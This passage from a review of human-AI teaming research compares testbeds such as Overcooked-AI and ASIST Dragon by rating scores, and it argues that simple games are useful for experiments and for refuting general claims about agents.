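| **Weighted total** | | **59, 59** | **62, 66** | **101, 101** |

*Neverwinter Nights*, a commercial role-playing game, scored 94 and 106. The commercial *Overcooked! 2* scored only 36 and 27, largely because researchers can't modify it or connect their own agents.

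Overcooked-AI scores 42 points lower than ASIST Dragon, and about half of that gap comes from data collection, which researchers could improve without changing the game. The two criteria most closely related to teamwork, team structure and task features, account for only 10 points of the gap for one rater and 6 for the other. ASIST Dragon had not yet launched, so the raters were partly judging a plan. The totals measure how well each testbed suited one company's research, not whether its results predict how real teams perform.

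### The case for simple testbeds

A more complex game can make an experiment worse. Asiala and colleagues warn that complex games take a long time to learn, and that errors by players who are still learning can hide the effect under study. Short, easy games also let researchers run more trials. Asiala and colleagues think a game can be useful for exploratory work if its mental demands are similar to those of the real job, even if the two look nothing alike. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) makes a similar case for Overcooked, on the grounds that players have to avoid both duplicating each other's work and colliding.

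Simulated kitchens also let agents practice much faster than a physical robot could. Jha and colleagues' agents take 3 billion steps in about five hours, which would take a robot making three moves a second about 32 years.

Researchers can also change one thing in a game and hold the rest fixed. Gessler and colleagues changed only how training games began, so they could trace much of the agents' trouble with unfamiliar partners to unfamiliar situations. Nobody could return the people and ingredients in a real kitchen to exactly the same places thousands of times. Yang, Liu and colleagues simplified a road crossing for the same reason, reducing it to two players who change speed, but they still included collisions and unequal stakes. Researchers could just as easily add penalties for contact to a cooking game.

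A simple test can also refute a general claim with one clear failure. Suppose a designer says that an agent can work with anyone who knows the recipe. The claim is false if the agent stops making soup in Cramped Room because a person has left plates on several counters, as the 2019 agents did, however well it does elsewhere. Success in Cramped Room is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it doesn't show how the agent would behave in a kitchen where a collision can hurt someone.
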